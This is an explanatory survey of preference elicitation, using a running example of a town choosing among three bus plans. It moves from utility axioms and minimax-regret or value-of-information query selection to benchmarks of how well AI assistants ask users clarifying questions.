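# Learning what a person wants from a few questions when their preferences are incomplete or change

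## Preferences, utility and the cycle of question and answer

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them, usually so that somebody else can choose on their behalf. A financial adviser does it before proposing a portfolio, a car-rental firm does it with a form about size and price, and companies that train language models do it when they pay people to say which of two replies is better. The person whose preferences matter is called the principal. The elicitor is the person or program that asks the questions and then recommends or acts, and each question is called a query. Research on the problem spans economics, statistics and computer science and goes back about a hundred years. Most of it rests on the assumptions that the principal can compare any two options, that these comparisons never form a cycle, and that the principal would give the same ranking next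 month.

### From comparisons to numbers

Mathematically, preferences are a relation between options, where x ≽ y means that the principal finds x at least as good as y. She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, if both hold. An option can be a sure thing or a lottery, and px + (1 − p)z is the lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.

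In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that a preference relation over lotteries must satisfy for a single numerical function, called a utility function, to describe it.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The principal can compare any two options | x ≽ y or y ≽ x | Every option has a place on one common line |
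| Transitivity | Comparisons chain together | If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | The places on the line agree with all the comparisons at once |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the one in between | If x ≽ y ≽ z, then y ~ px + (1 − p)z for some p from 0 to 1 | Each option has a definite number between those of the best and the worst |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone | x ≽ y exactly when px + (1 − p)z ≽ py + (1 − p)z, for p above 0 | The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by probability |

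The first two axioms yield only an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with utilities 0 and 5. An even chance of either option in the first pair has an average utility of 3, compared with 2.5 for the second. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four options stays the same, so the new numbers describe the principal's preferences just as well, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 to 3. Such averages are meaningful only once continuity and independence fix the relative distances between utilities. Together, the four axioms leave only the zero and the unit of the scale arbitrary, as with temperature. Because these are arbitrary, comparing one person's utilities with another's requires a further assumption.

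Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. The standard objection to independence is a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953. In a later version of it, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 in the second.

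Whether a person's preferences are complete depends partly on what "prefer" means. If preferring x just means choosing x, they are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If it means judging that x is better, the person may have no such judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The difference between choice and judgement is awkward for an elicitor, who observes choices but wants to learn about judgements.

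### The standard gamble

The oldest query in this tradition, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 before von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up, is also a way to build the utility function. The worst option is assigned utility 0 and the best utility 1. For any option in between, the questioner offers the principal a choice between that option for certain and a lottery over the best and the worst, and varies the chance of the best until she is indifferent. That probability is the option's utility. For example, a person choosing a holiday might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she would swap a sure trip to Bangkok for a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, but would not accept a smaller chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

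This procedure depends on each axiom. Continuity guarantees that the point of indifference exists. Independence lets the elicitor replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of getting the best option. Completeness guarantees that the principal has an answer at every probability the elicitor asks about. One side of the query is always a certainty, so a principal who gives certainty the extra weight that Allais's choices suggest will report utilities that are too high.

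Few people can state their exact point of indifference. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) therefore use a yes-or-no version of the question: would you take this option over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst? A yes means the option's utility is above 0.6, and a no means it is below. If the principal replies "I don't know", they suggest treating the reply as near indifference and recording that the two utilities are close. This is quite reasonable if preferences are complete, because the reply then has no other possible meaning.

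### Three bus plans

As a running example, suppose a town official has to choose among three plans for the bus network. Plan A runs fast services on a few main roads, plan C sends slow buses almost everywhere, and plan B is a compromise. Each plan has a score out of ten for speed and another for coverage. The official cares about both, with a weight w on speed and 1 − w on coverage, where w is between 0 and 1. Her utility for a plan is the weighted sum of its scores.

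| Plan | Speed | Coverage | Utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w | w is above 0.5625 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | w is between 0.4375 and 0.5625 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 − 8w | w is below 0.4375 |

The elicitor therefore needs only a rough estimate of one number, w. Suppose that w is 0.6. Plans A, B and C are then worth 5.8, 5.5 and 4.2, so B is 1.3 points above C, and A is 1.6 points above C. If these utilities also describe the official's attitude to risk, she will be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with an 81.25% chance of A and C otherwise. If she reported that probability, the elicitor could calculate w = 0.6 from that single answer. Other questions reveal nothing about w. For example, a coin toss between A and C is worth exactly 5 whatever w is, so every official of this kind prefers B to the toss.

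### The cycle

The elicitor starts with a set of utility functions that the principal might have, which in the example is the full range of w from 0 to 1. It asks a question, uses the answer to rule out part of the set, and decides whether the remaining set is good enough to act on. Boutilier and colleagues base this decision on regret, the utility lost by taking an option other than the best one for the principal. For each option, they compute the largest regret under any utility function still in the set, and they pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. If that regret is below a chosen threshold, they stop and recommend the option. Otherwise, they ask another question.

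Before the elicitor asks anything, choosing A or C could lose the official 8 points, while choosing B could lose her at most 3.5, so B is the cautious recommendation. Suppose the elicitor then asks her to compare A with B.

- If she answers A, then w is above 0.5625, A is best throughout the remaining range, and the elicitor can stop.
- If she answers B, then w is below 0.5625. B could still cost her 3.5 points (if speed means nothing to her), whereas C could now cost at most 1.

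After the second answer, an elicitor who will accept a loss of one point stops and recommends C, a plan the official has not been asked about. An elicitor who wants certainty asks the official to compare B with C, and either answer settles which plan to recommend. The same method applies in principle when options have many attributes. The range of w becomes a region in a space of several weights, and each comparison divides that region with a flat cut and keeps one side. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes this process for robots that learn how to move. How to choose the next query is a separate problem, and it matters because a well-placed cut removes far more of the region than a poor one.

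### Why there are only a few answers

Two questions were enough for the town, but most problems are larger, and the number of possible queries grows quickly as options are added. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 3 for three bus plans and 4,950 for a hundred. A product with thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible versions. Principals run out of time and patience, and if the principal is a specialist, each answer also costs money. Even learners that choose their queries carefully can need dozens. According to the Stanford course, a car in a driving simulator drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

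Stopping early can also make sense when the person is willing to answer more questions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that reaching the very best decision may take more effort than the improvement is worth, and that a near-optimal choice often requires only a fraction of the information. Asking the official one more question to avoid a possible loss of a tenth of a point is probably not worth her time.

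A few answers can go a long way because the elicitor makes assumptions about the structure of the principal's preferences. If the principal's tendency to choose one option over another could take any value for each pair, a hundred options would leave 4,950 numbers to estimate. If each option has a single utility, there are 99, because only the differences between utilities matter. If every option is described by two scores and a shared weight, as with the buses, the weight is the only number to estimate. The elicitor infers most comparisons from the assumed structure instead of asking about them, so the inferences are only as accurate as those assumptions.

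### Answers with errors in them

So far every answer has been correct. People misread, hesitate and contradict themselves, and an elicitor who treats each reply as final can cut away the true utility function at the first slip. The remedy is an answer model, which links the principal's utilities to the probability of each answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry gave it its later form in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It puts the probability that the principal picks x over y at

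P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

The formula follows if the principal reads each option's utility with a small random error, drawn from a particular distribution, and picks the option with the higher reading. When two options have equal utility, the principal picks each 50% of the time. The principal picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 95% of the time when it is three. If one point of utility counts as one unit in the formula, the official with w = 0.6 picks A over C 83% of the time but A over B only 57% of the time.

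Under this model, an answer changes the odds of different weights but no longer rules any out. When the official says that she prefers B to A, the odds of a weight of 0.3 against a weight of 0.8 rise nearly sevenfold. The higher weight remains possible because she may have misspoken. The elicitor can stop asking questions once the probable loss is small.

The Bradley–Terry model is popular as much for its convenience as for the evidence behind it. Comparisons are far easier to give than calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, and the model offers a simple way to turn comparisons into scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a formal measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry maximises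 it. Developers of language models use the same formula, with a neural network computing the utility of each reply. But a simple model can still be wrong, and fitting it produces scores with no sign of the error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted scores are then the ones whose predicted probabilities come closest, on average, to the real ones over the pairs that were actually compared, so the scores can depend on which pairs the elicitor asked about.

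### Where the picture can fail

The official may be unable to rank a pair. Fast buses for commuters and a bus stop in every village may seem so different to her that she finds neither A nor C better. She would also deny that they are equally good, since making A slightly faster would not settle the choice. No single w describes such preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent them with a set of utility functions instead. The elicitor in the cycle above also worked with a set, but that set represented what the elicitor did not yet know and would have shrunk with more questions. The set here describes the official's own preferences, and could remain as wide as before even after a perfectly truthful interview.

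She may also have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of utilities fits all three, and Fang and colleagues list such cycles among the patterns that Bradley–Terry cannot represent. An efficient elicitor is likely to miss the cycle. Once she chooses A over B, it infers that w is above 0.5625 and stops without asking about A and C. Boutilier and colleagues note that none of their own strategies ever asks a query that the user could answer inconsistently.

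Her preferences may also change over time. The four axioms describe preferences at one moment and don't require them to stay the same. If w is 0.6 in spring and 0.4 by autumn, she satisfies every axiom on both dates, but her best plan changes from A to C. A recommendation of A that was right when she gave her answers in spring is 1.6 points worse for her than C by autumn.

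## How the next question is chosen

An elicitor with time for only a few questions needs a way to compare possible questions before asking one, and there are two main families of methods for this. In the first, the elicitor keeps a set of utility functions that fit the answers so far and plans for the worst case among them. In the second, it assigns a probability to each utility function and averages over them using those probabilities. Both are easiest to explain with a principal who satisfies every assumption, so the town official in this section can rank all three bus plans and has one fixed weight w.

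### Guarding against the worst case

In the first family, one quantity serves both for recommending an option and for choosing a question. If U is the set of utility functions still possible, Boutilier and colleagues define the maximum regret of an option x as

MR(x) = max over u in U and options x′ of [u(x′) − u(x)].

Minimax regret is the smallest value of MR(x) over all options. To judge a question, the elicitor works out minimax regret after each possible answer and takes the larger figure.

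When w can be anywhere between 0 and 1, plan B achieves the minimax regret of 3.5. Suppose the elicitor asks "A or C?", two plans that tie at w = 0.5. If the official says A, then w is at least 0.5 and A is worth at least 5, so B, which is always worth 5.5, can beat it by at most 0.5. The same reasoning applies to C if she says C. Either answer therefore reduces minimax regret from 3.5 to 0.5. "A or B?" is a worse question because the possible loss is still 1 if she answers B. The best question doesn't include B, even though the elicitor would have recommended B without asking.

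Checking every question in this way takes too long when there are many options. One of Boutilier and colleagues' test problems was renting a car, with 26 features and almost 62 billion possible combinations. The simplest of several shortcuts they tried is to take the utility parameter with the widest remaining range and ask whether its value is above the midpoint of that range. With n parameters and a total uncertainty of m, this reduces minimax regret to any chosen level ε within n log₂(m/ε) questions. The official has only one parameter, w, and the midpoint question splits its range at the same point as "A or C?". The shortcut performed poorly on the car problem because it asked about combinations that no firm could supply.

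A better shortcut is to consider only two options, the current recommendation and the option that could beat it by the most, and ask about the least certain parameter in either. With simulated customers who always answered correctly, this cut minimax regret on the car problem from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. On a house-buying problem, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Computing each car question took 83 seconds on average, but limiting this to five seconds barely changed the results. Few people would answer 80 questions about a rental car, though Boutilier and colleagues consider such numbers reasonable when the stakes are high.

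Each of those questions concerned a single parameter. For comparisons between whole options, Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the principal to compare the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most. They expected this to work well but did not test it. On the bus plans, this method produces "A or B?" or "B or C?". Either question leaves a possible loss of 1, while "A or C?" would have left 0.5.

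The elicitor stops once minimax regret falls below a threshold, and can then promise the principal that she will lose no more than this threshold. Boutilier and colleagues mention procurement clients who want such a promise even when a large loss is unlikely. Critics find minimax regret too cautious, and object that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would pick the third. The promise holds only if the principal's preferences stay fixed, because each answer permanently rules out some utility functions. If the official's weight changes during the interview, the remaining set of utility functions may no longer contain her true one, and the elicitor cannot detect this from the calculation.

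### Questions fixed in advance

So far the elicitor has waited for each answer before choosing the next question. *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) calls this online elicitation. In offline elicitation, the elicitor chooses all the questions at the start. Paper questionnaires have to work this way, as do controlled studies in which everyone must see the same questions. The paper's main application is housing homeless people in Los Angeles County, which had about 22,000 places for an estimated 58,000 people. Officials there have to trade fairness against efficiency, much as the town official trades speed against coverage.

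Suppose the town's elicitor must identify the best plan with certainty. Offline, it must include both "A or B?" and "B or C?", so every official answers two questions. Online, it can start with "A or B?" and stop if the answer is A. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the answer is A 44% of the time, and officials answer 1.56 questions on average. Starting with "A or C?" would always require a second question, so "A or B?" is the better opening question here. "A or C?" is better if the elicitor will ask only one question and a small loss is acceptable, so the best opening question depends on the stopping rule.

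Choosing a whole questionnaire optimally takes a lot of computation. The direct method is to solve one optimisation problem for every combination of questions and answers. Ten items give 45 pairs to ask about, with two possible answers to each, so three questions require 90³ = 729,000 problems, and eight questions require more than four thousand trillion. Vayanos and colleagues say that real applications usually use eight to ten questions. They rewrite the task as a single large optimisation problem that standard software can work on in pieces, but they prove that the task is NP-hard even with only two options to recommend, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

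Vayanos and colleagues also consider an elicitor who maximises the principal's worst possible utility instead of minimising her worst regret. On the bus plans, this makes every question pointless. Plan B guarantees 5.5, and an official with w = 0.5 cannot get more than 5.5 from any plan, so no answers can improve the worst case. They prove the same result for any problem in which every blend of two available options is itself available. Minimising regret avoids this problem because regret is measured against the best each official could have had, and this is a good reason to prefer it for choosing questions.

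Vayanos and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and later relax these assumptions to allow inconsistent answers. In their basic model, as in Boutilier and colleagues' model, all the answers describe one fixed utility function.

### Going by the average

In the second family, the elicitor starts with a probability distribution P over utility functions. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which we can write as EU*(P). A question q with possible answers r is then worth

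EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · EU*(P after r) − EU*(P).

The next question can be chosen by its expected value of information, which is the average improvement in the final recommendation from hearing the answer first. Decision analysts were using this measure by the 1980s, and Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr applied it to eliciting utilities in 2000. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) made it practical for very large catalogues.

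If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, plans A and C each have an expected utility of 5 and plan B has 5.5, so the elicitor would recommend B. If the person is asked "A or C?" and answers A, the average w becomes 0.75 and plan A's expected utility rises to 7. If they answer C, plan C's expected utility rises to 7. The question is therefore worth 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 points.

| The elicitor learns | Largest possible regret | Expected utility of the recommendation | Value of information |
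|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 5.50 | 0 |
| The answer to "A or B?" | 1.0 | 6.97 | 1.47 |
| The answer to "A or C?" | 0.5 | 7.00 | 1.50 |
| The exact value of w | 0 | 7.03 | 1.53 |

With one good question, the elicitor gains 98% of what it could gain from knowing w exactly. The two questions hardly differ on average, but the worst case after one is twice as bad as after the other.

The natural stopping rule is to ask only while the best available question is worth more than the effort the principal spends answering it. After "A or C?", a second question is worth at most 0.03 points. An elicitor who guards against the worst case would still see a possible loss of 0.5 and might keep asking.

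A question can provide a lot of information and still have no value for the decision. After the official says A to "A or C?", the elicitor could ask whether she would give up three points of coverage for one of speed. This splits the remaining range of w in half, so the answer provides a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can. But A is the right recommendation either way, so the answer is worth nothing. "A or B?" provides only about half a bit but is worth 0.03. Vendrov and colleagues say they choose questions by value because often only a small part of the information bears on the decision.

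The averages depend on the prior, the elicitor's starting distribution. If the prior limited w to between 0.45 and 0.55, every question would have a value of zero and the elicitor would recommend B, so an official with w = 0.9 would lose 2.7 points. Boutilier and colleagues argue that good priors over utility functions are hard to construct, and that a good average doesn't help a person who gets a bad recommendation. Vendrov and colleagues work on recommender systems, where a company can derive the prior from its records of past users. That approach seems reasonable for films but poorly suited to a town that is choosing a bus network once.

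With a single distribution over fixed utility functions, the order of the answers also makes no difference, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from today.

### A million options

A million books form about 500 billion possible pairs, and the elicitor must search the whole catalogue for the best recommendation after each answer. Even with 1,682 films, Vendrov and colleagues needed more than a day to find the best question by checking every pair.

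The method relies on a theorem by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. The elicitor can take any question, find the option it would recommend after each answer, and ask the principal to choose among those options instead. If the principal answers without error, the new question is worth at least as much as the old one. After asking "A or B?", the elicitor would recommend A if the principal answered A, and C if the principal answered B. Asking "A or C?" instead raises the value from 1.47 to 1.50.

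For large catalogues, Vendrov and colleagues first treat every combination of features as an available item. The value of a question then changes smoothly as its items change, so a program can improve the question in small steps, as when training a neural network. Finally, the program uses the theorem's replacement step to get back to real items. On a million books, two versions of the method took about one to three seconds per question. A simpler search took under a second when 100 sampled users represented the possible preferences, but 4 to 18 seconds with 500.

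The fast method can miss the best question, because its small steps can end at one that is better only than similar questions. On the book data, its first question had a value of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. All these methods also look only one question ahead. In the film tests, an exhaustive search for the most valuable question reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but was no longer the best later on.

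### The saving over random questions

For the bus plans, choosing the question carefully helps very little, because a pair picked at random is worth 1.48 on average, 0.02 less than the best pair.

The saving grows when the elicitor needs a precise estimate and has many options to ask about. Suppose there are enough plans to cut the range of w at any point, and the official makes no mistakes. Questions that halve the range reduce it to 1/32 of its original width after 5 answers. If each question instead cuts the range at a random point, the expected width after K answers is 2/(K + 2) of the original, which reaches 1/32 after 62 answers. When there are several weights to estimate, there are more ways to waste a question.

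In tests by Vendrov and colleagues, asking readers about random pairs of books worked significantly worse than asking about chosen pairs. The researchers suggest that the books in most pairs were too alike for the answer to reveal much, or that the readers differed too little. The good methods differed less from one another. On artificial data, regret started at 10.45, and the new method reduced it to 1 in five questions, while three older methods took seven.

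### When some answers are wrong

The two questions differ more in value when the official can make errors. If one point of utility counts as one unit in the Bradley–Terry model, "A or C?" is worth 1.40 and "A or B?" is worth 1.11, a gap of 0.29 compared with 0.03 without errors. Her utilities for plans A and C are usually further apart than those for A and B, so she is less likely to pick the wrong plan when choosing between A and C.

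Suppose she has answered A to "A or C?" and the elicitor can ask one more comparison. Under this model, the most valuable one is the same question again, worth 0.06, because no single answer to either of the others would change the recommendation. This odd result follows from the assumption that her errors are independent. A real official would probably remember her first answer and repeat it.

Errors also invalidate the minimax regret guarantee. Suppose the official with w = 0.6 answers C by mistake. The elicitor rules out every w above 0.5 and recommends C. It calculates that she will lose at most 0.5 points, but she actually loses 1.6.

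*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with simulated principals who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The task was to find the best of 1,000 options, which differed on three to six criteria. Besides the two main families, the paper tested its own method, which starts with 4,000 possible sets of weights and counts how many of the answers so far would have to be mistakes for each set to be right. It stops when all the sets within two mistakes of the lowest count agree on the best option. One version picks questions quickly by asking the principal to compare the options that the most surviving sets rank first. The other looks for the question that splits the surviving sets most evenly.

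| Method | Average number of questions | Share of trials that found the best option | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5 to 17 | 28% to 60% | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| Value of information | 12 to 36 | 97% to 100% | 2.6 to 5.5 |
| Counting mistakes, quick version | 11 to 36 | 97% to 100% | 0.04 |
| Counting mistakes, even splits | 12 to 28 | 99% to 100% | 0.3 to 4.8 |

With three criteria, minimax regret took an average of 4.6 questions and found the best option 60% of the time. The chance of answering that many questions without an error is 62%, so a single error usually prevented the method from finding the best option.

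The comparison is somewhat unfair to minimax regret. Escamocher and colleagues counted a recommendation as a failure unless it was the best of the thousand, even if the principal would hardly have noticed the difference. Their simulated principals were also as likely to err on an easy comparison as on a close one, whereas under Bradley–Terry most errors occur on close calls, where they do little harm. Still, the ranking of the methods makes sense, because the successful ones used about twice as many questions and the extra correct answers outweighed the mistakes. More errors would require still more questions. With the stopping rule unchanged, the quick version's accuracy on a four-criterion problem fell to 94% when a fifth of the answers were wrong and to 88% when a quarter were.

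This method also assumes that the principal has one fixed set of weights. If she changes her mind halfway through, it counts some of her sincere answers as mistakes. When answers are unstable, even careful questioning can fail altogether.

### Other kinds of question

Most of the questions so far have asked the person to choose between two options, but there are other kinds. The table shows the value of one example of each kind, using the bus plans and assuming that all values of w are equally likely and that the person answers without error.

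| Kind of question | Example | What the answer reveals | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A or C? | Whether w is above 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Gamble | B for certain, or a 90% chance of A and otherwise C? | Whether w is above 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Choice from a set | Which of the three plans is best? | Which of three ranges w is in | 1.53 |
| Rating | How good is A, out of ten? | The exact value of w, if the official uses the same scale as the elicitor | 1.53 |
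| Critique | What would you change about B? ("I'd trade coverage for speed") | Whether w is above 0.5, if she means point for point | 1.50 |

Ratings are the most informative in theory, but they are the least reliable in practice because calibrated scores are much harder to give than comparisons. A critique is easy to give, but the elicitor has to guess how much coverage the official would trade.

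Asking a person to choose from a larger set gives more information per answer but also means more reading. In the film tests of Vendrov and colleagues, the best methods needed five or six pairwise questions to reduce regret to a tenth of its starting value. With sets of five films, they needed only three or four questions, but the viewer has to consider 15 to 20 films instead of 10 to 12.

Shorter descriptions also save effort. Two cars with dozens of features are hard to compare, so Vendrov and colleagues generate some partial comparisons, such as a truck against a coupe with everything else equal. If utility is a weighted sum of features, the omitted features don't affect the answer. Vayanos and colleagues suggest excluding pairs that are nearly identical or that differ in too many ways. None of these experiments measured how tired or confused real people became, so the best balance between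 information and effort remains uncertain.

### Priorities that the principal volunteers

Principals also volunteer preferences without being asked. A traveller who types "cheap and clean hotel" has named two priorities and put them in order. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) uses such statements in a bandit problem, where a system makes a recommendation in every round and learns from how it turns out. "Proactive" describes the user, who volunteers the priorities; the system does not choose any questions. Every poor recommendation counts against the system, whereas the elicitors above were judged only on their last one.

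Cao and colleagues model the ranking of priorities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. They prove that stated priorities alone are not enough to identify the best option, however many the system collects. In the model, a person's statements depend only on the differences between their weights, but the best option can also depend on the size of the weights. Suppose the bus official's weights did not have to add up to 1. Weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on coverage make A the best plan, by 5.8 points to 5.5. Weights of 2.2 and 2.0 differ by the same 0.2 and produce the same statements, but make B the best, by 23.1 to 21.8. A system that relies only on the statements will keep making the same mistake, and its total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

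Cao and colleagues learn the differences from what users say and the overall size from how much users like what they get. Total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as √(T log T), compared with √T · log T for an earlier method that used only the reactions. Ignoring constants, that is about a threefold improvement at 20,000 rounds, the length of their tests on hotel and beer reviews. In those tests, the new method had the lowest regret of those compared. It also tolerates some misunderstood statements, such as requests misread by a language model, but the paper proves that no method can recover the priorities from statements alone once half of the statements are scrambled.

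Their users' preferences are less fixed than those of the other principals in this section. A traveller's weights can vary from one round to the next, so that price matters more on one trip and location on another, but the average they vary around has to stay the same over all 20,000 rounds.

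## Questions in ordinary language from AI assistants

In the methods above, the elicitor starts with a list of everything the principal might care about, such as a car's 26 features or a bus plan's two scores, and only has to learn how important each one is. A language model assistant has no such list when someone asks it to plan a holiday or explain a diagnosis. It has to work out what to ask about, so it can discover preferences that the designer of a questionnaire would not have thought of. But nobody can calculate its largest possible regret, because the set of possible utility functions has not been written down.

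### From a sentence to a preference

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, describe the task formally. They assume a large set of attributes along which a reply could vary, such as its warmth or its use of technical terms. Only a few of these matter for any one task. The user's profile for that task gives each relevant attribute j a preferred value v_j and a weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. At each turn the model either asks about one attribute or gives its final reply r, which scores

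Σ w_j · g_j(r, v_j),

where g_j is a grade, up to 5, for how well the reply matches the preferred value. The bus official's utility is a weighted sum of the same kind, but here the model must also guess which attributes belong in it.

A wrong guess can lead the assistant to recommend the wrong plan. Suppose the official with w = 0.6 also cares about evening services, which get a fifth of her total weight, and plans A, B and C score 2, 7 and 7 on them. The plans are then worth 5.04, 5.8 and 4.76 to her. An assistant that asks only about speed and coverage will learn exactly how she trades one against the other, but it will recommend A, which is 0.76 points worse for her than B, and more questions about the same trade-off won't reveal the mistake.

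The assistant must also decide whether to ask or act. In principle, it could do this by calculating the value of information, but many assistants rely on the model's own judgement. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents (models that write and edit software largely on their own) often miss necessary questions when they decide this way. The paper's alternative is to generate a wide range of possible questions and keep those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, this method did better than three others at asking necessary questions and omitting unnecessary ones.

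The assistant must also interpret the reply. If the official says that speed matters "a bit more", she might mean any w from 0.5 to 0.6, and her best plan changes from B to A at 0.5625. The assistant could reasonably stop asking questions and recommend B, which scores at most 0.3 points below her best plan anywhere in that range. But the range is the assistant's own interpretation of "a bit more", and if she meant 0.7, B scores 1.1 points below her best plan.

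An assistant that stores an answer for later also needs to know when the answer applies. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants precise medical terms while revising for an exam and plain language when she is ill. An assistant that has stored only "likes technical terms" will wrongly use them when she is ill.

### Preferences that vary with the problem

Li and colleagues tested whether models can find such preferences. They took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, which range from competition mathematics to social common sense, and paired each problem with ten invented people, each with a profile for that problem, giving 10,000 cases. Another model played the user, answering questions factually but offering no extra information. The 21 models tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were from the generation of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which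 is now more than a year old.

Each model was tested under three conditions: with no information about the user, with up to five turns of conversation, and with the user's full profile. A score of 0 means that asking questions was no better than giving a generic reply, and 100 means that it was as good as seeing the profile. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, so in those cases the model would have done better not to ask. The best score was 40 (Gemini 2.0 Flash on a mathematics competition) and the worst was −50 (o3 on a logic test). These extremes may be exaggerated, because the score is calculated by dividing by the gap between the generic reply and the fully informed one, and a small gap magnifies small differences.

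The models asked few questions, on average 1.42 or 1.48 (the paper reports both figures). Models that asked more tended to match the user better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, longer conversations helped on social problems and hurt on mathematics and science. Personalising also made the answers less accurate. Models got 65.2% of problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking, so about two-thirds of the loss came from having to satisfy the user's preferences rather than from having to ask about them.

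In this test, language models decided which attributes mattered to each invented person. When three human annotators checked a sample, the models' labels agreed with the majority 61.5% of the time, while guessing would have scored about 50%. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be failures to guess what another model thought a person would want. The profiles also cover only preferences about a reply's tone and way of explaining things, not about what to buy or do.

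### Fixed, flexible, impossible and newly formed preferences

*ACCORD* (August 2026) is a benchmark with 100 shopping tasks, which draw on 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks, which offer about 14 options for each booking. GPT-5.1 plays the user from a script with four kinds of preference. The scores below are ranges across five assistants: Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

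| Kind of preference | Example | When the simulated user reveals it | Shopping score | Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | A shoe size | When the assistant asks | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | A king-size room, if possible | Admits flexibility once the assistant reports difficulty | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Impossible to satisfy | A colour that is out of stock | Offers a fallback once the assistant says so | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
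| Formed on seeing information | Carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe | When the assistant mentions the feature | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an assistant that misses one still gets between 0.3 and 0.7 points in the travel tasks. If a miss gets 0.5 on average, Claude's score of 0.93 means it satisfied about 86% of flexible preferences, slightly below its 88% for fixed preferences.

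Preferences formed on seeing information are difficult because the assistant can't ask about them directly and has to mention the right feature first. This is probably why the shopping scores are so low, since an assistant that describes a few of a million products is much less likely to mention the feature than one that describes a few of 14 hotels. Those scores are rough, though, because the shopping tasks contain only about 35 such preferences. On travel, three of the five models did worse on impossible preferences than on these, one of them only slightly, so the figures in *ACCORD* don't quite support its claim that these are the hardest kind for every model in both settings.

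Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, satisfied every preference in only 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. An average travel task has 11 preferences, so even a model that met each one 87% of the time, independently, would meet all 11 in only about a fifth of tasks.

Telling the models to consider at every step whether they were unsure what the user wanted, and to ask if so, made little difference to the GPT and Claude models. The other two asked so many questions that they often ran out of time, and the share of travel tasks that Llama finished fell from 96% to 23%.

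### Questions that pay off in later tasks

An assistant that remembers answers can use them more than once. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a preference that costs 0.15 to ask about, in effort and lost privacy, and improves each task that uses it by 0.05. No single task justifies the question, so an assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, but four tasks gain 0.20 between them. In general, the question is worth asking if

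expected total gain over future tasks − cost of asking > 0,

which here means more than three uses.

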